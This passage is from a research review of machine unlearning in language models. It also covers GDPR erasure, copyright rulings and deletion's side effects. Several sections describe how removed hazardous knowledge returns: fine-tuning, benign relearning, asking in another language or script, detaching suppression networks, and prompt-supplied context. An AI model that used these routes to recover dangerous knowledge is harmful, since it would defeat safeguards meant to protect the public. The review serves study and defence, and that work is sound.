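Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* that outside auditors can't compare a proprietary language model with a retrained one, because they can't see its training data. The researchers restate the goal of unlearning as a model that no longer memorises the unwanted content and keeps everything else. By that standard, the main question about RMU is whether the knowledge can come back.

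### Relearning and gaps between languages

The hazardous knowledge can come back with a little further training. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning an unlearned model on the cybersecurity texts restored its score on the WMDP cybersecurity questions. They concede that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", since it changes only three layers. In a review of later work, O'Brien and colleagues report that attackers can consistently undo existing tamper-resistance techniques within several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer.

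Harmless training data can have the same effect. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) re-examined a claim that text on a closely related topic brings back the most knowledge. They tested gradient ascent and a more stable related method, but not RMU, on WMDP and two other benchmarks. When they trained on each set of texts for the same number of steps, the advantage of related topics largely disappeared.

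The form of the fine-tuning sentences mattered more than their subject. Yoon and colleagues tested this on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors, by making a model forget ten of them. After enough gradient ascent, fine-tuning on other facts about the forgotten authors did not bring back their names. But fine-tuning on questions about different authors restored the names within a few updates if the questions had the form "What is the full name of the author born in…". Rewording the forget set in many ways before unlearning made this recovery much weaker. The unlearning had evidently suppressed the answer to one style of question and left the fact in place.

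Users may be able to recover removed knowledge without training the model, by asking in another language. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, taught models facts in one language, removed them in that language and tested 174 combinations of language and script. They measured how much more probable the right answer was in these models than in a model that had never learned the facts. After RMU, only 18% of the other languages had lost at least 90% of this advantage, and the worst kept about 75% of it. A method that combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set did better. With it, 71% of languages lost at least 90% of the advantage, and the worst kept about 26%.

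Even a change of alphabet can be enough to get around unlearning. In one example, a model was made to unlearn a fact using questions in Hindi written in Latin letters. The probability of the right answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001 for a question in that script, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 for the same question in Hindi's own script. Unlearning in every language would close more of these gaps, but in Skow and colleagues' experiments it did more damage to facts the model was meant to keep. Choosing a few languages carefully reduced the remaining access to unlearned facts by 8% to 27% compared with choosing them at random.

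These were mostly invented facts that the models had learned through fine-tuning. Models may have learned hazardous knowledge in many languages at once during pretraining, so the gaps for WMDP could be larger or smaller.

### When the developer keeps the weights

Li and colleagues respond to the relearning results by arguing that an attacker can't fine-tune weights that only the developer holds. A developer that lets customers fine-tune the model through its interface can run the unlearning again before serving the fine-tuned model. This is a good answer to relearning, but it doesn't address gaps in the unlearning that a user can exploit by switching language. It also gives no protection once someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them.

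Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Routing for Unlearning*, rely on suppression alone. They attach small networks that turn down selected neurons when the input concerns a forgotten topic, and leave the original weights untouched. On TOFU, a statistical test found no significant difference between the resulting model and one trained without the forget set. They conclude from a separate set of adversarial questions that the knowledge is "gone, not merely harder to reach". That can't be right for anyone who holds the weights, since they could detach the networks.

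### Distilling into a fresh model

Distillation means training one model to imitate another's outputs. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used it to test whether making a model behave as if it had unlearned an ability is enough to remove that ability. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean text, and another on English alone. To remove the first model's Korean, they trained it to imitate the English-only model until their outputs matched almost perfectly. When they then fine-tuned both on Korean, the originally bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only one, because its weights had kept something that its outputs did not show.

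A randomly initialised model that imitated the same outputs relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. It seems that imitation passes on the behaviour but not what lies unused in the old weights. So Lee and colleagues propose unlearning first and then distilling the result into a fresh model. To save compute, their method UNDO starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned model instead of an entirely new one:

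$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $\theta_{\text{suppressed}}$ is the unlearned model's weights, $N$ is random noise, and $\beta$ sets the noise level. This $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to destroy. A higher value slows relearning but requires more training to repair the model.

At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60–80% of the compute. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. But those results come from small models built for the experiment. On WMDP, with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2, UNDO made RMU more resistant to relearning but lowered MMLU accuracy by 4.9% on average across its settings, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect the cause was too little training, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much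 text as the original pretraining.

This is promising, but it takes far more compute than approximate unlearning was meant to need. The extra compute is easiest to justify for developers who already planned to distil a large model into a smaller one.

### Filtering the data before pretraining

O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens after removing documents likely to teach hazardous biology. They flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list of suspect keywords. The stricter filter removed every flagged document, about 8–9% of the total, while a looser one used a classifier to review flagged documents in the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

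The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text, over ten times what earlier safeguards withstood. They showed no loss of unrelated abilities. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that redirects activations much as RMU does.

This is much stronger evidence of removal than a low WMDP score after RMU. But the unfiltered model reached only about 50% on the biology questions, so the result may not carry over to far more capable models. Filtering also can't help a developer who discovers the problem after training.

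O'Brien and colleagues report that, as of August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and other developers of leading models had mentioned filtering harmful content out of their pretraining data. None had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they judged success, so outsiders could not tell how well the filtering worked.

### Knowledge that returns through the prompt

Shumailov and colleagues argue that even exact unlearning can't reliably stop a model from doing something forbidden. If a developer removes everything about tigers, the model still has the concepts "cat", "big" and "striped", because it needs them to describe other animals. A user can define a tiger in the prompt as a big striped cat, and the model can then reason about tigers. Shumailov and colleagues call this "ununlearning", and conclude that developers will still need to filter a model's inputs and outputs.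 They explicitly exclude unlearning for privacy from this argument.

Their paper has no experiments, but O'Brien and colleagues' results support its argument. The filtered models did well on biology questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but every defence they tested failed when an attacker combined fine-tuning with such passages.

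How much this matters depends on what the attacker already has. Someone who can find the right passage could read it without the model, and O'Brien and colleagues note that a model with a search tool would probably help such a person very little. A model that can work out the missing knowledge from harmless facts is more worrying. A more capable model can fill larger gaps this way, and a developer can't remove all the underlying chemistry and biology without making the model useless to students and scientists. Neither paper measures how much a strong model could reconstruct.

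## What weak guarantees mean for privacy and copyright requests

Pawelczyk's papers give legal demands as a main reason to study unlearning. The in-context unlearning paper cites both deletion requests and copyright takedowns. In the poisoning study, Pawelczyk and colleagues conclude that their results cast doubt on whether current methods are valid for protecting privacy in real applications.

That is a technical judgement. They do not say in either paper what the law requires of a model or whether a company breaks the law by using a weak method, so any legal conclusion from their results is an inference.

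### Whether the right to erasure covers model weights

Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, lets people require a company to erase their personal data without undue delay. They need a ground, such as having withdrawn the consent the company relied on, and there are exceptions, such as for freedom of expression. The company normally has a month to respond, or three months in complex cases. A company can delete a row from a database in that time, but it often can't retrain a large model.

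Article 17 clearly applies to a file of training records. It applies to a model's weights only if they contain personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. No single weight records a person's net worth, but some models can recite parts of their training data. Whether Article 17 covers trained models is "still very much up for debate", according to Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, though machine learning researchers often assume that it does. They think that requiring a whole model to be erased because one person asked would probably be an extreme reading of the law.

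Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that large language models store no personal data. On that view, people can demand erasure from a system's inputs and outputs but not from the model itself, and unlawful training does not make later use of the model unlawful.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, disagreed five months later. According to its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), authorities must decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. A model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that anyone could extract personal data from it or obtain such data by querying it, using any means they are reasonably likely to use. This seems the better view, because some models memorise personal details and others don't.

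The EU's Court of Justice has since held, in *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), that data with names replaced by codes are not necessarily personal data for everyone who holds them. The case was not about AI, but similar reasoning could make a model's weights personal data for a developer who can extract names from them but not for a customer who can't.

The EDPB's test is whether personal data can be extracted from a model, whereas Pawelczyk's Gaussian test detects any leftover influence, so failing the Gaussian test doesn't show that the model contains personal data. But developers can support a claim of anonymity with evidence that their model resists state-of-the-art attacks. A standard membership test could mislead an authority that accepted it as such evidence, since most of the eight methods passed that test while leaving detectable influence.

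That evidence can matter a lot when a developer has trained a model unlawfully. If the model still contains personal data, the EDPB leaves it to authorities to decide how far the unlawful training affects later use. A different company that deploys the model should first check how it was developed. But if the developer makes the model anonymous before deployment, the GDPR no longer applies to running it, and the unlawful training should not affect its later use. This gives developers a strong incentive to claim that unlearning has made a model anonymous.

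In a legal commentary on EDPB Opinion 28/2024, Velli (2024) notes that people can ask a company to erase data it processed unlawfully. The law firm CMS's summary, *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, lists measures that authorities might order, including fines, retraining, and erasure of part or all of the dataset.

### One erasure request and four responses

Suppose Alice asks a company to erase her record, which it used to fine-tune the scoring model described earlier. The company could respond in four ways, and each would justify telling her something different.

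| Response | What the company can truthfully say | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | "We did not train our current model on your record." | Training files and logs, to confirm that the record and its copies were absent and that the current weights came from that run |
| Approximate unlearning | "We used a method that left little detectable influence when we tested it on similar records." | Shadow-model tests on many deleted records, with retrained models for comparison |
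| In-context unlearning | "Our service behaves roughly as if we had not trained it on your record, but we still hold the record." | The prompt sent with each query, and LiRA-Forget results for the whole service |
| Output filter | "We try to stop our service from revealing your details." | Repeated attempts to get the details past the filter |

Retraining lets a company make the strongest claim, but only about what went into the model. Bogen and colleagues describe a model retrained without one person's data but with data on many similar people. A user who enters that person's address and demographic details might still get a correct guess about their health. The company also has to find every copy of the data, and it may be unclear what counts as that person's data. For example, if someone asks the company to remove photos of them from an image model's training data, it must decide whether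 to delete a family photo in which they stand in the background.

With approximate unlearning, an auditor can assess the method but can hardly certify a single deletion. The trace a record leaves in a model can be too faint to detect by testing that record alone, so a negative result is almost no evidence that the record's influence is gone. Testing many records gives much better evidence about the method, but Hayes and colleagues found that models forget different examples at different speeds, so the method may still handle a particular person's record badly.

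In-context unlearning is hard to call erasure, because the company has to keep using Alice's record. It fits Article 17 better as a temporary measure until the company retrains the model.

An output filter wouldn't help Alice much here, because when the model scores Eve, it outputs one word, which contains nothing about Alice to block. A filter makes more sense for a chatbot that might repeat Alice's address, though the filter may need to store the address to recognise it.

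Suppression does have a legal precedent, however. In 2019, the Court of Justice ruled on requests to remove links from Google's search results. Bogen and colleagues point out that Google had to keep the information out of its results in the relevant countries but did not necessarily have to delete it from storage. The comparison with AI is limited because a search engine links to pages other people publish, whereas Alice's company collected her record itself.

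Filters are also what most developers use. *Technologist Roundtable* (Gray and Smith, 2025) summarises a July 2025 meeting of academics and regulators held by the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit organisation. The experts agreed that developers were not yet routinely using exact or approximate unlearning. They discussed collecting deletion requests and handling them together at the next scheduled retraining, which would spread the cost. But one expert expected developers to retrain from scratch less often as their model families mature, so Alice could wait a long time. Saving copies of the model during training might help, because the developer could restart from the last copy made before the unwanted data entered.

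### Copies in the weights and copies in the output

Under copyright law, whether a model's weights contain a copy of a work is a separate question from whether its outputs infringe copyright. Two European courts reached different conclusions about weights a week apart in November 2025.

In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a German music rights society sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts. The Munich Regional Court held that the models contained the lyrics in reproducible form and that this was itself a reproduction under copyright law. It found that the exception for text and data mining did not apply. The court also held OpenAI responsible for the infringing outputs, rejecting the argument that users were to blame. The judgment was open to appeal.

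In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs, because its weights did not store or reproduce them. Getty had already dropped its claims about training, as well as those about outputs after Stability blocked the prompts in question. In December 2025, the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on whether the model was an infringing copy.

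The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because each court applied its own country's law and the Munich court had evidence of outputs that reproduced lyrics almost word for word, while the English court no longer had an output claim to decide. But their consequences for unlearning differ. Under the Munich ruling, an output filter would leave the infringing copy in the weights, so the developer would have to change the weights or retrain. Under the English ruling, the weights would not infringe, and blocking certain outputs might be enough.

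Even the Munich ruling probably requires less than Pawelczyk's standard. It concerned lyrics that anyone could retrieve, and a statistical trace from which nobody can reconstruct a line is not obviously a copy. A rights holder might reasonably accept a method that fails the Gaussian test if it makes the work unrecoverable. But it is hard to show that a work is unrecoverable, because relearning and switching languages can both bring back knowledge that ordinary prompts no longer reveal.

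Deleting one copy of a work from the training data may not prevent infringing output, since the data may also contain duplicates, long quotations and imitations. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because the data included people's own photographs, for example from Disney World. Gray and Smith report that a developer could train a classifier to find every passage of the first Harry Potter book, but that doing this for every copyrighted book might not be feasible.

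This also weakens a defence that AI companies might try in court. A company could retrain its model without the plaintiff's work, show that the output is still similar, and argue that the work was not the cause. But other copies or adaptations of the work may have remained in the training data. A plaintiff who points to a difference between the two models' outputs has a similar problem, since two training runs on identical data can produce different outputs.

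### Removal, suppression and reasonable effort

Bogen and colleagues argue that removing data from a model and suppressing its outputs serve different purposes. If Alice objects that a company used her data without consent, blocking certain outputs doesn't address her complaint. If Disney objects to pictures of Mickey Mouse, deleting particular training images may not stop the model from drawing him. Neither approach controls what people do with outputs that look harmless, and both can damage knowledge the developer meant to keep.

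Suppression also can't follow the boundaries of copyright law. US law allows some parodies of a character and prohibits some close copies, and even courts struggle to distinguish fair uses from infringing ones. No formula determines when two works are "substantially similar", the US test for infringement. A filter strict enough to catch every infringing Spiderman would probably also block lawful parodies and other superheroes in similar colours. The filter would also need information about what Spiderman looks like, so that information would remain in the system as a whole.

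These mostly conceptual arguments would apply even to a perfect unlearning method. Pawelczyk argues instead from experiments that current methods don't achieve even the narrower aim of removing chosen examples. Seth Neel, his co-author on both unlearning papers, is one of the many co-authors of Bogen and colleagues' paper, but Pawelczyk is not, so its legal arguments shouldn't be attributed to him.

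Bogen and colleagues suggest that regulators could accept imperfect methods. Regulators could expect a developer's best efforts to remove particular data and suppress related outputs, without seeking massive fines if something similar still appears. The 2019 Google ruling gives this some support, because the court accepted measures that would "at the very least, seriously discourage" users in the EU from reaching the links.

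The case for accepting imperfect unlearning is stronger under the EU's AI Act, which regulates the safety of AI systems. Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, point out that the Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy and to reduce the remaining risk to an "acceptable" level. If the model becomes accurate enough, a developer who uses unlearning to remove mislabelled examples doesn't have to prove that every trace is gone, and may not even have to find every bad example. They caution that removing only part of the bad data can backfire, according to some studies.

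By this standard, gradient descent might be enough for some uses, since it undid most of the damage from indiscriminate poisons. But the Act also requires high-risk systems to have measures against data poisoning, and a backdoor that still works after unlearning would be hard to call acceptable.

Marino and colleagues expressly exclude the GDPR, so their argument doesn't automatically apply to Alice's request. Article 17 requires a company to erase personal data, which is more than reducing a risk to an acceptable level. Marino and colleagues also don't count output filters as unlearning, so they don't defend the method most developers use.

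The Future of Privacy Forum's roundtable indirectly supports the reasonable-effort view. One expert observed that tests of removal and suppression give only a probability that a system will behave as intended, so a regulator who relies on them has to decide how much remaining risk to accept. The experts also wanted each test to fit the method's purpose, such as a test for copying when the method is meant to stop word-for-word copying, or a test for facts about people when it is meant to protect privacy.

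But the roundtable did not endorse a reasonable-effort standard, and Gray and Smith take no position on whether models contain personal data. At least one participant argued that what a model stores matters even if the model rarely outputs it, because users can get around filters. The meeting was also not independent of Bogen and colleagues' paper, since two of the four academics Gray and Smith thank for attending had co-written it.

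A reasonable-effort standard seems workable as long as regulators specify which tests count. Otherwise a company could use a method that takes little compute, pass a weak membership test and claim it had made a reasonable effort. Pawelczyk's work is most useful to regulators here because it shows which kind of evidence they shouldn't accept.

### When deletion harms other people

Deletion can also harm people who didn't ask for it, even when it works perfectly. Before he turned to unlearning methods, Pawelczyk studied one such harm with Biega and colleagues in *On the Trade-Off between Actionable Explanations and the Right to Be Forgotten* (2022). The paper examines algorithmic recourse, which is advice on how to reverse an automated decision. A lender might tell a rejected applicant that earning $500 more would get the loan approved. If someone else then has their data deleted and the lender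 retrains the model, the applicant may earn the extra money and still be rejected.

For linear regression, the effect of deleting one person can be calculated exactly. Removing example $i$ changes the model's weights by

$$\mathbf{d}_i = (\mathbf{X}^\top \mathbf{X})^{-1}\mathbf{x}_i \,\frac{r_i}{1-h_{ii}}$$

where $\mathbf{X}$ contains everyone's data, $\mathbf{x}_i$ is the deleted person's data, $r_i$ is the model's error on that person, and $h_{ii}$ measures how unusual their data are. If $\check{\mathbf{x}}$ describes an applicant who has followed the advice, deleting any one person changes the applicant's score by at most $\lVert \check{\mathbf{x}} \rVert \max_i \lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert$. The most disruptive deletions therefore tend to involve unusual people whom the model predicts badly. Recourse methods also look for the smallest change that reverses a decision, which leaves applicants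 close to the threshold, where a small shift in the model can undo their progress.

The team tested this on law school records and home-equity credit data. According to the abstract, removing as few as 2 training examples can invalidate up to 95% of the advice, but in the detailed results it took about 5 deletions for linear models and about 9 for models that approximate very wide neural networks. These are worst cases, because an algorithm searched for the most damaging examples to delete. Random deletions did much less harm.

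The study shows that a few deletions can do great damage, but not that they usually do. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest leaving the most influential examples out of training, which reduced invalidation by up to 6 percentage points in early tests. A lender could also honour the advice it has already given.

The legal conflict is less clear than the technical one. Pawelczyk and his co-authors treat recourse as a right under the GDPR, but the law does not expressly promise advice that will stay valid. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a case about automated credit assessment, the Court of Justice suggested that a company might explain a decision by stating the extent to which different personal data would have changed the result. Such an explanation of a past decision resembles recourse but doesn't guarantee the outcome of a future one.

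Hayes and colleagues found that approximate unlearning can weaken the privacy of people whose data stay in the model, and exact unlearning may do so too. Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, 2026) retrained image classifiers without the deleted pictures and ran a membership test on the pictures that remained. On CIFAR-10, the share that the test correctly identified as training data rose from 80% to 91%. These figures don't include false alarms, so part of the increase could come from the test flagging more pictures overall.

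Their main attack gives better evidence because it has to distinguish deleted, retained and never-used pictures. It compares a model's outputs before and after unlearning. They tested it against an exact unlearning method, which retrains only the parts of the model that used the deleted data. The attack scored 96.5% on deleted pictures and 94.3% on retained ones, on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. Someone who had queried both versions of a model could often work out whose data the company had deleted. Of the three defences Fu and colleagues tested, dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, gave the best balance between privacy and accuracy.
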